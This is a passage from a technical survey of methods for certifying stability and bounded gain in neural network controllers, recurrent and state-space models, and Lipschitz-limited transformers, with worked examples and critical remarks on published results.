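The method so far assumes an exactly known linear plant. To relax this, Yin and colleagues add an unknown component Δ that takes a signal p from the plant and returns a signal q. They describe Δ with an integral quadratic constraint, which limits p and q over a period of time instead of at each instant. A simple example is

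0.01 Σ p(t)² − Σ q(t)² ≥ 0, with both sums running from step 0 to any step T

This inequality limits the gain of Δ to 0.1. It allows Δ to have memory, so q may respond to p with a delay, as the output of a slow actuator would. (In continuous time the sums become integrals, which explains the name.) More general versions first pass p and q through a linear filter, which lets the designer describe errors that are larger at some frequencies than others.

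Yin and colleagues use such a constraint in the proof by adding it to the Lyapunov inequality and summing over time. The function V now depends on the states of both the filter and the plant. If the program has a solution, the loop is stable for every Δ that satisfies the constraint.

The extra robustness shrinks the certified region. In the one-neuron example, suppose the actuator may deliver up to 10% more or less than the commanded input at each step. Guaranteeing a return to the target now requires 0.9α > 0.2, which reduces the certified range from 5.0 to 4.5.

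An integral quadratic constraint can also describe the neurons more precisely. The local slope limits compare a neuron's current output with its value at the target. An off-by-one constraint compares the neuron's outputs at two successive steps, using the fact that the slope of tanh is limited between any two points. However, the filter adds one state variable per neuron, which makes the semidefinite program larger.

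### The pendulum and the car

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated machines. Both had controllers with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, which they trained by reinforcement learning, adjusting each network by trial and error to earn a higher reward.

The first machine was an inverted pendulum weighing 0.15 kg and 0.5 m long, with a motor limited to 0.7 newton metres. The torque from gravity depends on the sine of the angle θ, so the plant is not linear. Yin and colleagues treated the difference θ − sin θ as the unknown component Δ and bounded it for angles up to 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees. The program found an ellipse of starting angles and speeds inside this range from which the controller provably brings the pendulum upright.

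The second was a car that had to hold its position in a lane at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h. Its state consisted of its distance from the lane edge, its heading error and the rates of change of both. The uncertainty set contained every linear steering error with a gain of at most 0.1. The program certified a region with local slope limits alone, and a larger one when Yin and colleagues added off-by-one constraints. The determinant of P⁻¹ rose from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. They describe the determinant as proportional to the region's volume, but an ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so the region became about 1.9 times as large, not 3.4 times.

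The car's certificate covers only a straight road. The training included bends with radii down to 200 m, but the analysis treats road curvature as a disturbance and sets it to zero. A region of attraction gives no guarantee under a persistent disturbance. In the one-neuron example, a state that starts at 4.9 returns to the target without a disturbance but diverges under a constant disturbance of 0.1. The certificate also holds for only one speed, because the car's equations depend on speed.

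### Plants with uncertain coefficients

Sometimes an engineer knows the form of the plant's equations but only a range for each coefficient, for example because tyres wear. *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2023) considers plants x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) in which A and B are interval matrices, meaning that each entry may take any value in a known interval.

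The inequality of Yin and colleagues is not linear in A because it contains products such as AᵀPA. Zhang and Xu rewrite it as a larger inequality that is linear in A and B. If a linear inequality holds for two matrices, it also holds for every matrix between them. So one only needs to test the corners of the set, where each entry takes its lowest or highest value.

The number of corners doubles with every uncertain entry. A plant with two states and one input has at most 64 corners, but one with four states and one input can have more than a million. Zhang and Xu note that the general problem is NP-hard. They derive three conditions that take less computation to check, which are sufficient for stability but not necessary, and prove that the three are equally conservative.

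If the plant's coefficient in the one-neuron example can lie anywhere between 1.0 and 1.4, the worst case is 1.4, and the certified range falls from 5.0 to about 2.5.

### Disk margins

In aviation, regulations already express robustness requirements as gain and phase margins. The disk margin covers simultaneous changes of both by multiplying the loop by a complex number

f = (1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), where δ is any complex number with |δ| < α

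The absolute value of f is the change in gain, and its angle is the change in phase. The possible values of f fill a disk around 1, and the disk margin is the largest α that keeps the loop stable for every f in the disk. Another parameter can shift the disk if the gain is more likely to rise than to fall, or the reverse. Seiler and colleagues give the example α = 2/3, which allows the gain to halve or double, or the phase to shift by about 37 degrees if the gain doesn't change.

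For the linear controller u = −0.7x from the first section, α is about 1.03, which guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.32 to 3.14 and phase shifts up to 55 degrees. The margins calculated separately for gain and phase are almost the same as these, so in this simple loop changing both together is hardly more dangerous than changing only one.

A neural network has no fixed frequency response, so the definition must change to cover neural controllers. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler replace the number δ with any system whose gain is below α, including nonlinear and time-varying systems. They describe these systems with an integral quadratic constraint and the neurons with quadratic constraints. A semidefinite program can then test whether a given α is safe, and repeating the test with different values of α gives the largest one it can certify.

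They also enforce the margin during training. After each reinforcement learning step, the program checks whether the new controller still has the required margin. If it doesn't, a second program moves the controller's weights to nearby values that do. This second program is not convex in its direct form, because the weights multiply the entries of the Lyapunov matrix. A change of variables removes most of these products, and the method holds the remaining multiplier fixed while it solves for the other variables.

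The test system was a 1 m flexible rod standing on a cart. The guaranteed margin was α = 0.353, which corresponds to gain factors from 0.70 to 1.43 and phase shifts up to 20 degrees. The certified network, which had 2 internal states and 16 tanh neurons, earned an average reward of about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000. A linear controller with the same guaranteed margin averaged about 1,500, and networks without any guarantee averaged about 3,000. Each average is over three training runs per controller.

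The guarantee applies to a simpler model with a rigid rod, while the training simulation used the flexible one. The flexible rod is outside the certified set. According to the paper's equations, a rapidly oscillating force accelerates its tip in the opposite direction to the rigid model's, a phase difference of 180 degrees. The controller worked on the flexible rod in simulation, but the proof doesn't explain why.

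### Checking the exact equations

The methods above replace every nonlinear function with an inequality, even when engineers know its formula. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) keeps the exact formulas for the controller and the known part of the plant, and uses a quadratic constraint only for the unknown part.

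The proof relies on α,β-CROWN, a program that verifies properties of neural networks. It computes a lower bound on a formula's value over a box of possible inputs. If the bound is positive, the formula is positive everywhere in the box. Otherwise the program can divide the box and check the pieces separately.

For a disturbance d and a state x, the formula places two requirements on an energy-like function V. Whenever V(x) ≤ ρ, the next state must also satisfy V ≤ ρ, so a state that starts in this region stays there. In that same step, V may rise by at most γ²‖d‖² − ‖x‖². Summing this bound over time shows that the gain from d to x is at most γ.

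Training adjusts both the controller and V, which is partly a neural network. Each round searches for states, disturbances and model errors that violate the requirements, and training then concentrates on these counterexamples. After training, α,β-CROWN searches for the largest ρ for which it can prove that the requirements hold.

The plant was again a pendulum of 0.15 kg and 0.5 m, and the controller had 2 internal states and 8 neurons. In one experiment, γ was 100 and the pendulum was subject to a disturbance of up to 0.075 newton metres, a tenth of the motor's limit. The other experiment had no disturbance, but the torque could differ from the command by up to 25% at each instant. The table gives the area of the certified region, in radians times radians per second, and the total computing time.

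| Method | Area with disturbance | Time | Area with torque error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 0.16 | 0.03 min | 0.80 | 0.03 min |
| α,β-CROWN, no training | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained V | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained V and controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The final regions were 78 and 10 times as large as those from the semidefinite program. Most of the improvement came from the verifier. In the first experiment, it certified a region 51 times as large without training, using the same controller and V. The factor of 78 probably overstates the advantage over semidefinite methods in general, because the baseline could only scale a fixed ellipsoid, while the program of Yin and colleagues also optimises the ellipsoid's shape.

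The certified gain of 100 is very loose. For a disturbance that stays at 0.075, it permits a root-mean-square state of 7.5, combining radians and radians per second. The certified region probably limits the pendulum's motion more tightly than the gain does. The check also excludes a small neighbourhood of the upright position, because α,β-CROWN can prove only strict inequalities and both sides are zero there. The torque error has to stay within its limit at every instant, so the certificate doesn't cover an actuator that lags. Extending the method to integral quadratic constraints would allow for lag, but this remains future work.

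### Certificates for deep networks

As with LipSDP, a program that describes every neuron becomes too large for deep networks. An alternative is to summarise the network by its Lipschitz bound and apply the small-gain theorem. The matrix inequality for the loop then doesn't grow with depth, but the result can be very conservative, because a single number leaves out which inputs the network amplifies and in which direction its output moves.

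Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, developed a method between these two extremes. They compare two trajectories of the same loop, which avoids having to know where its equilibrium is. If Δx is the difference between the network's inputs in the two trajectories and Δu the difference between its outputs, they summarise the network by the inequality

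ΔxᵀY₁Δx + 2ΔxᵀY₃Δu + ΔuᵀY₂Δu ≤ 0

where Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are matrices that the method can choose. Setting Y₁ = −I, Y₃ = 0 and Y₂ = I/L² gives ‖Δu‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖, which is the ordinary Lipschitz bound and leads back to the small-gain test. Other choices of Y₁ allow different bounds for different input directions, and Y₃ records whether the output tends to move with the input or against it.

The method begins with a fixed Y₁ and uses a fast Lipschitz algorithm, such as LipDiff or one of the ECLipsE family, to process every layer except the last. Solving a small semidefinite program then gives Y₂, Y₃ and the Lyapunov matrix. A second program improves Y₁, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds. For a network with 20 layers of 50 neurons, the full program needs a matrix with about 1,000 rows, while the reduced one needs about 100 rows regardless of depth.

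Wang and colleagues tested the method on two artificial plants, each with an unmodelled component described by two integral quadratic constraints, and on a simulated docking manoeuvre. In the docking test, a standard linear controller steered a 12 kg spacecraft, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons added a correction. The thrust in each of the two channels could be off by up to 5%. The table gives the best certified bound on the gain from differences in the disturbance to differences in the output, so lower is better.

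| Plant and network | Full program | Reduced method | Small-gain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, 20 layers of 50 | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| One state, 80 layers of 50 | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| One state, 5,000 layers of 50 | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five states, 20 layers of 50 | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Five states, 5,000 layers of 50 | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Docking, two hidden layers of 256 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

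In the docking test, the small-gain bound was 56% higher than the full program's, while the reduced method's was only 7% higher. All computations ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. For networks of up to 120 layers with 20 neurons each, Wang and colleagues report that the reduced method took about as long as the small-gain test. These times cover one check at the final bound, not the search for it. At 5,000 layers, LipDiff also ran out of memory, and ECLipsE did not finish within an hour. The bounds in those rows come from faster and looser algorithms, which may explain why the bound for the one-state plant is higher there.

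The method requires the rest of the loop to be stable without the network, because it allows each neuron's slope to be anywhere between 0 and 1 over all inputs, and if every slope is 0, the network's output never changes. In the docking test, the linear controller provides this stability. The one-neuron controller at the start of this section would fail the method's test because its plant is unstable without the controller.

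A successful certificate shows only that any two trajectories approach each other if there is no disturbance. Wang and colleagues construct a loop that passes the test but whose state never settles, because the uncertain component keeps changing. If one trajectory settles at a point, all the others converge to it.

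## Can a sequence model be built with a fixed limit on how strongly it amplifies disturbances?

Most of the certificates so far come from trying to prove a bound after training. If the proof fails, the network must be repaired or retrained. An alternative is to compute the network's weights from a second set of numbers, using formulas that keep the network within the bound whatever those numbers are. Training then adjusts the second set by ordinary gradient descent, and no training step can break the guarantee. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, call this a direct parameterisation.

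### Forcing a recurrence to be stable

The simplest sequence model has one state:

x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t)

If |a| is below 1, the gain from u to x is |b|/(1 − |a|). Suppose we want this gain to stay below a chosen limit γ. If training adjusts a directly, a single step could move it from 0.98 to 1.01 and make the model unstable. So let training adjust two unrestricted numbers p and q instead, and set

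a = tanh(p), b = γ(1 − |a|) tanh(q)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the recurrence is stable and its gain is below γ for every p and q. The formulas can also produce any stable recurrence with a gain below γ, given a suitable p and q.

A low limit on gain forces a model with a long memory to give each input a small weight. With a = 0.99, the state still holds about 37% of an input after 100 steps. But a constant disturbance accumulates over the same period, so with γ = 1 the input weight b can't exceed 0.01.

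With several states, a becomes a matrix A, and limiting its entries one by one no longer works well. The matrices [0.5, 2 ; 0, 0.5] and [0.5, 0 ; 2, 0.5] are both stable, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.5. Revay and colleagues instead start from a matrix inequality that guarantees stability and construct weights that always satisfy it, using the fact that XᵀX + εI is positive definite for any matrix X and any ε > 0.

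The one-state case shows how this works. Let X be any 2 × 2 matrix, let M = XᵀX + εI, and set

a = 2m₂₁ / (m₁₁ + m₂₂)

Because M is positive definite, |m₂₁| is less than √(m₁₁m₂₂), which is at most the average of m₁₁ and m₂₂, so |a| < 1. If the rows of X are (1, 2) and (3, 4) and ε is negligible, then m₁₁ = 10, m₂₁ = 14 and m₂₂ = 20, and a is about 0.93. For n states, X has 2n rows and columns, the entries of M become n × n blocks, and A = 2(M₁₁ + M₂₂ + Y − Yᵀ)⁻¹M₂₁, where Y is another unrestricted matrix.

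### Recurrent equilibrium networks

For nonlinear models, Revay and colleagues use contraction as their notion of stability. A model is contracting if, for any two starting states and any input sequence that both copies receive,

|xᵃ(t) − xᵇ(t)| ≤ Kαᵗ|xᵃ(0) − xᵇ(0)|

for some K > 0 and some α below 1. In other words, the model forgets where it started at an exponential rate. This suits learned models because it holds for every input, including inputs unlike those in the training data.

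Their model, the recurrent equilibrium network or REN, combines a linear system with a layer of neurons:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B₁w(t) + B₂u(t) + b₁

w(t) = σ(D₁₁w(t) + C₁x(t) + D₁₂u(t) + b₂)

y(t) = C₂x(t) + D₂₁w(t) + D₂₂u(t) + b₃

Here σ is an activation function such as relu or tanh, and w(t) holds the neurons' outputs. Since w(t) appears on both sides of the second equation, the neurons can depend on one another within a time step. In general, a program has to find w(t) by iteration. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and the program can compute them in order. An ordinary deep network is a special case in which each layer feeds the next.

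Like the certificates in the previous sections, the proof of contraction uses a quadratic constraint on each neuron's slope and a Lyapunov function ΔxᵀPΔx for the difference between two trajectories. But a solver no longer has to search for P and the multipliers, because they and the weights all come from one positive definite matrix built from X, as in the one-state example. Extra terms in that matrix impose a chosen Lipschitz bound γ on the map from input sequences to output sequences. Similar terms can impose other quadratic constraints, such as passivity, which roughly means that the system can't release more energy than it receives.

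Revay and colleagues tested the models on vibration measurements from an F-16 aircraft. A shaker on one wing vibrated the structure, and the models had to predict the readings of three accelerometers. Each model had about 118,000 parameters. The table shows results for RENs whose neurons can be computed in order. Test error is a percentage of the size of the true signal, and the middle column gives the largest amplification found by a gradient-based search for harmful input changes.

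| Lipschitz limit | Largest amplification found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none (contraction only) | 91.0 | 16.2% |

For the tightest limit, the true Lipschitz constant must lie between 8.8 and 10, so the certified bound of 10 is at most 14% too high. This is much better than most of the bounds on finished networks, whose looseness was unknown. At a limit of 100 the gap is wider, but we can't tell whether the bound is loose, the search missed the worst case, or the network didn't need all the amplification it was allowed.

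Limiting amplification makes the model less accurate, and the error nearly doubles between no limit and a limit of 10. However, most of the reduction in sensitivity seems to be possible with a much smaller loss of accuracy. In a search over small adversarial input changes, a standard recurrent network amplified the change by a factor of 980, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control its memory) by 290, and the REN without a prescribed limit by 91. That REN's test error was also slightly lower than the LSTM's.

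Contraction also gives a simple way to build an observer, a system that estimates a hidden state from measurements. Suppose a contracting model predicts the next state correctly whenever its current estimate is correct. The true trajectory is then one of the model's possible trajectories. Since these all converge to one another, the estimate converges to the true state from any starting guess. If the one-step predictions can be wrong by up to ρ, the final error is at most 2ρ/(1 − α) times a factor that depends on P.

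Revay and colleagues trained such an observer on a simulated reaction-diffusion process, a simple model of combustion, with 51 points in space and a single sensor in the middle. The observer started from a wrong state and soon tracked the true one, while a plain simulation from the same wrong state never did. The observer's trajectories provably converge to each other, but their convergence to the true state depends on ρ, which training can only estimate from samples.

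### Removing the slow step

The equations for w(t) make RENs slow. Even when a program can compute the neurons in order, it has to work through them one after another, which wastes the parallel hardware of a graphics processor. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, remove this step by setting D₁₁ to zero and replacing the layer of neurons with a deep network φ whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1:

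w(t) = φ(C₁x(t) + D₁₂u(t) + b₂)

The deep network has an incremental gain of at most 1. By the small-gain theorem, applied to differences between trajectories, the loop is therefore contracting if the linear part's gain from w back to the network's input is below 1. A direct parameterisation like the one above keeps that gain below 1.

Barbara and colleagues argue that the small-gain condition is less conservative for R2DN than it often is for finished networks, because training adjusts both halves of the loop. Control engineers often rescale the signals between two systems to pass a small-gain test that the original pair would fail. In R2DN, training can absorb this rescaling into the weights of the linear part and the network.

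They compared R2DN with RENs of similar parameter counts, again using the version whose neurons can be computed in order. The first three rows give the time for one step, and the last two give the time to classify an image that the model reads pixel by pixel.

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibrations | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22 times |
| Reaction-diffusion observer | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30 times |
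| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 46 times |
| MNIST digits, pixels shuffled | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27 times |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 15 times |

R2DN was slightly less accurate on the F-16 data and on CIFAR-10, but better as an observer. These experiments cover only contracting models without a chosen Lipschitz limit. Barbara and colleagues also derive a version with such a limit, but it requires D₂₂, the direct linear path from input to output, to be zero. They warn that this may reduce accuracy when the limit is tight, so the accuracy results may not apply to this version.

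### State-space models with a prescribed gain

RENs and R2DNs must still process a sequence one step at a time, because each nonlinear step depends on the result of the previous one. Structured state-space models (SSMs) avoid this by keeping the recurrence linear and applying the nonlinear functions separately at each step. They have become an alternative to transformers for long sequences, including text.

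A linear recurrence is easy to parallelise because two steps can be combined into one. Applying h → ah + d₁ and then h → ah + d₂ is the same as applying h → a²h + ad₁ + d₂. A parallel scan combines all neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, so 2,048 steps need about 11 rounds. The scan is efficient if A is diagonal, because multiplying diagonal matrices takes little computation.

Most SSMs keep their linear parts stable, but stability alone does not limit the gain. For a single diagonal entry λ with input weight b and output weight c, the gain (the H-infinity norm) is |bc|/(1 − |λ|). Entries with |λ| near 1, which give the model its long memory, can therefore contribute a large gain even if their weights are small.

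Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *L2RU*, built an SSM with a prescribed gain. A matrix E first maps the input u to an internal signal y₀. Each layer then passes the signal through a linear system gᵢ and a nonlinear function μᵢ, and adds the result to what it received:

yᵢ = μᵢ(gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)) + yᵢ₋₁

Finally a matrix H maps the last signal to the output. If gᵢ has a gain of at most γᵢ and μᵢ a Lipschitz constant of at most ζᵢ, the layer's gain is at most 1 + γᵢζᵢ. The gain of the whole model is then at most

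‖E‖ × ‖H‖ × (1 + γ₁ζ₁) × (1 + γ₂ζ₂) × …

L2RU rescales H so that this product equals the prescribed limit. The individual γᵢ and ζᵢ can therefore vary freely during training. The product also bounds the difference between two outputs, because every component is either linear or has a Lipschitz bound.

This last step multiplies separate bounds, so it has the same weakness as the product-of-norms bound. With three layers and γᵢζᵢ = 1 in each, the product allows for eightfold amplification, and H shrinks the output accordingly. If the layers never reach their worst cases on the same signal, H shrinks the output more than the limit requires.

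For the linear systems gᵢ, Massai and colleagues offer two parameterisations. The first covers almost every linear system within the gain limit, provided the numbers of inputs, states and outputs are equal. Its drawback is that the matrix A is dense, so the program has to simulate it step by step. The second keeps A diagonal, with entries

λⱼ = exp(−exp(pⱼ) + i exp(qⱼ))

where pⱼ and qⱼ are unrestricted and i is the imaginary unit. The size of λⱼ is exp(−exp(pⱼ)), which is always below 1. The construction then shrinks the input and output weights until a matrix inequality for the gain holds. But it fixes the Lyapunov matrix in that inequality in advance, as a function of A, so it misses some systems that satisfy the limit.

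Massai and colleagues trained the dense and diagonal versions to fit a purely linear target with eight states and a gain of 3, under gain limits between 1 and 12. The dense version had the lower error at every limit and recovered the target's gain when the limit was somewhat above 3. With the limit at exactly 3, its gain stayed slightly lower because the formulas become numerically delicate near the boundary. The diagonal version's gain remained well below 3 even under loose limits.

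Massai and colleagues also tested complete models with about 1,370 parameters on Cascaded Tanks, a benchmark in which a model predicts the water level in two connected tanks that can overflow. The dense version had an average test error of 0.316 and took 83 seconds to train, while the diagonal version had an error of 0.430 and took 13 seconds. They estimate that these errors would rank about 6th and 16th among the benchmark's entries. However, they let training choose the gain limit in this test, so the results show that the architecture can learn the task, but not how well it would perform with a fixed limit.

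The diagonal version's speed advantage grows with sequence length. For sequences of moderate length with many states, the dense version can be about as fast, because the parallel scan only shortens the computation across time steps.

### Using these models as controllers

Even a stable network can destabilise a plant it controls. Revay and colleagues describe one way to avoid this for linear plants. A conventional controller stabilises the plant and runs a model of it alongside. The network receives only the prediction error, the difference between the measured and predicted outputs, and adds a correction to the control signal.

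If the model is exact, it also predicts the effect of the correction, so the correction doesn't affect the prediction error. This means there is no feedback loop through the network, so any contracting network leaves the system stable. In a test with disturbances of up to 10 and a control signal limited to 5, a nonlinear network responded strongly to small disturbances and less strongly, relative to their size, to large ones. A linear correction had to respond in proportion to the disturbance, so it responded too weakly to small disturbances and didn't bring the output back to zero.

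If the model is wrong, the correction affects the prediction error and creates a feedback loop, so the network's gain matters. Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, consider the simpler case where a network is connected directly to a plant. If the plant's gain is at most γₚ, they limit the gain of an L2RU controller to just below 1/γₚ. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is then stable before, during and after training, whatever the training objective.

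The plant must already be stable. In the running example, the controller u = −0.7x gives a loop with a gain of 2, so an L2RU could add any correction with a gain below 0.5. Zakwan and colleagues point out that simulations of an unknown plant usually give only a lower estimate of its gain, while the theorem needs an upper bound.

Zakwan and colleagues use their controller to steer four simulated wheeled robots past obstacles to their goals. They report a gain of 18.573 for the robots and therefore limit the controller's gain to about 0.054. The robots reached their goals without colliding, and the researchers conclude that the limit caused no appreciable loss of expressivity.

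The guarantee for these robots is hard to accept as it stands, because the printed equations give them infinite gain. Each robot's new position is its old position plus a movement set by the control signal. A robot that moves for one step and then stops stays displaced forever, so an input of finite energy produces an output of infinite energy. The figure of 18.573 may refer to robots with an inner position controller, but the equations don't include one. The theorem itself holds for any plant with a known finite gain. It doesn't cover collisions, which the controller avoids only because training penalised them.

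### Why attention has no global limit

In self-attention, each token's vector produces a query, a key and a value. For each token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every key, turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, attribute self-attention's lack of a Lipschitz constant to these dot products, which can grow without limit.

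An example with three tokens makes this concrete. Let each token be a single number and let queries, keys and values all equal the token itself. Suppose the tokens are x, R and −R. The attention output for the first token is

(x e^(x²) + R e^(xR) − R e^(−xR)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xR) + e^(−xR))

At x = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is 0. A small change in x shifts weight towards R or −R, and the slope of the output at x = 0 is (1 + 2R²)/3. This is 67 for R = 10 and about 6,700 for R = 100. Since R can be any number, no single constant bounds the slope for all inputs.

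The weights in this example are all 1, so limiting the weight matrices isn't enough. The tokens must also stay within a known range. Many transformers ensure this by rescaling their vectors to a standard length, but dividing a vector by its length has an unlimited slope near zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator keeps the slope finite. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) notes that the official code of LipsFormer, an earlier Lipschitz transformer, sets this constant to zero in one step and so may have no finite bound.

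### Training transformers under a limit

Newhouse and colleagues removed these rescaling steps. They used a modified form of attention, changed how each block's output is added to its input, and limited the spectral norm of the weight matrices throughout training. Unlike a direct parameterisation, their method corrects the weights after each training step.

Whether training keeps a weight matrix's spectral norm bounded depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With Muon, the spectral norm of each update is at most the learning rate η. Suppose each step also shrinks the weights by a factor 1 − λη, which is called weight decay. A matrix with norm w then has a norm of at most w(1 − λη) + η after the step, so its norm can never grow past 1/λ. AdamW, a more common optimiser, doesn't limit its updates in this way, so its weight decay doesn't guarantee this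 bound.

Weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, including small ones that do no harm. Newhouse and colleagues designed a soft cap that mainly affects the large ones. It applies the polynomial s − αs³ to every singular value s, and then s + αs³ to the result. With α = 0.1, this reduces a singular value of 1 by 2.7% but one of 0.5 by only about 0.2%. The method uses only matrix multiplications, without computing the singular values. With Muon, choosing α correctly at each step provably keeps every singular value below a chosen limit.

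A simple network trained on CIFAR-10 had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 with the soft cap and Muon, and 7,619 with AdamW and weight decay. Both versions classified about 45% of unmodified images correctly, but the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under strong attacks.

The results for transformers depended heavily on scale. Accuracy here is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly in unseen text.

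| Transformer | Text | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million parameters | Shakespeare | below 2 | 60% |
| 145 million parameters | internet | below 10 | 21.2% |
| 145 million parameters | internet | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |
| 145 million parameters, ordinary training | internet | none | 39.4% |

The first row isn't comparable with the others because both the text and the model differ. On internet text, the model with a bound below 10 lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy, and the model that matched the baseline had a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

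A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify anything in practice. With a logit margin of 10, the certified radius would be about 10⁻²⁶³. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so any change a computer could make to the input would be larger than the certified radius.

But the model may be far less sensitive than this bound allows. Newhouse and colleagues add and multiply separate bounds for the components, so the total has the same weakness as the product of norms. A hundred factors of about 440 would reach 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer, so its signals don't grow as much as the bound allows. A model with small activations could still respond steeply to a small change, though. A search for harmful changes, like the one Revay and colleagues ran, would give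 a lower limit on the true constant.

The comparison between 21% and 39% also needs care because a Lipschitz bound means little without the margins between output scores. Dividing the 39.4% model's output scores by 10²⁶⁴ would reduce its bound to 1 without changing its accuracy. The gap therefore shows the result of Newhouse and colleagues' training under a tight limit, not the best accuracy possible with a bound of 10.

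### What Lipschitz transformers can represent

One possible explanation for the lost accuracy is that Lipschitz transformers can't represent the functions that language requires. Furuya and colleagues address part of this question with a redesigned attention layer. For a token x and a context of tokens y, the layer computes

x − η Σ p(y) Ay

where p(y) is the usual attention weight, based on the dot product of x and Ay. In ordinary attention the value matrix is independent of the one that sets the weights, but here both are A.

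This restriction bounds the layer's slope. With the context held fixed, the slope of the weighted average is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ay under the attention weights. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and R², where R is the length of the longest Ay, so the slope of the whole layer has eigenvalues between 1 − ηR² and 1. If η is at most 2/R², the layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to x is at most 1. A similar restriction gives the same bound for the small network after the attention step, which becomes x − τWᵀrelu(Wx + b) with τ at most 2/‖W‖².

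Furuya and colleagues prove that transformers with these layers can approximate any function whose Lipschitz constant with respect to x is at most 1 and whose dependence on the context also has a fixed limit, as long as the tokens stay in a bounded region. The result holds for contexts of any length. The architecture doesn't enforce the two limits by itself, because the transformers also contain input and output matrices that can take any value. The theorem therefore covers only those transformers that, as a whole, satisfy both limits. It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

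The limit on the context may be the harder one for language. Furuya and colleagues treat the context as a distribution of tokens and measure how far the distribution moves. If one of n tokens moves by a distance d, the distribution moves by at most d/n, so a function with limit C can change its output by at most Cd/n. In a context of 1,000 tokens, replacing one token can change the output by at most Cd/1,000. A model whose output must depend on a single name in a long document, or on a single "not", needs a C that grows with the length of the text.

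## What does training against the worst case achieve?

The models in the previous section keep their gain below a limit because of the formulas that produce their weights. Researchers can also leave the architecture alone and change what training minimises. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its average loss. Training against the worst case instead looks for

min over θ of ( max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, δ) )

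Here Δ is the uncertainty set, and δ is one member of it, such as a disturbance, an error in the plant model or a change to the training data. The inner maximum is the model's loss under the most harmful δ. If training solved this problem exactly and the result were 0.3, the model's loss would be at most 0.3 for every δ in Δ.

In the running example, let the plant coefficient lie between 1.0 and 1.4, the controller be u = −kx, and the loss be the gain from w to x. With k = 0.7, the worst-case gain is about 3.3. The worst multiplier is the larger of |1.0 − k| and |1.4 − k|, which is smallest at k = 1.2, where the worst-case gain falls to 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

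This improvement applies only to the chosen set. In the first section, one step of measurement delay destabilised the loop with k = 1.2 but not with k = 0.7. The set contains no delays, so the optimisation did not account for them. Training against the worst case in a set can therefore make a system more fragile to anything the designer left out of it.

### H-infinity control as a game

An unlimited disturbance could do unlimited damage, so the inner maximum needs some restriction. A designer can cap the size of the disturbance or charge for it. H-infinity control, which designs controllers for low energy gain, uses a charge. Imagine an opponent, the disturber, who chooses w to maximise

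Σ x(t)² − γ² Σ w(t)²

while the controller tries to minimise the same quantity. The disturber pays γ² for each unit of energy it uses. (Practical designs also add the energy of the control signal to the first sum.)

This game follows from the definition of gain. Suppose the state starts at zero. A gain of at most γ means that Σ x(t)² is at most γ² Σ w(t)² for every disturbance, so the disturber's score can't exceed zero. Doing nothing gives a score of zero, so zero is the maximum. If the gain exceeds γ, some disturbance gives a positive score, and making that disturbance ten times as large multiplies the score by 100, so the score has no maximum.

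With k = 0.7, the gain in the running example is 2. At γ = 3, the disturber can't score above zero. At γ = 1.5, a constant disturbance of 0.1 holds the state near 0.2 and adds about 0.04 − 2.25 × 0.01 = 0.0175 to the score each step it continues. The smallest γ for which some controller keeps the score finite is the lowest gain any controller can achieve, which here is 1, at k = 1.2.

Engineers can solve the game exactly for linear systems. For nonlinear systems, *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes such games as intractable beyond a few dimensions. Neural network researchers therefore usually replace the exact solution with two networks trained against each other, often in turns.

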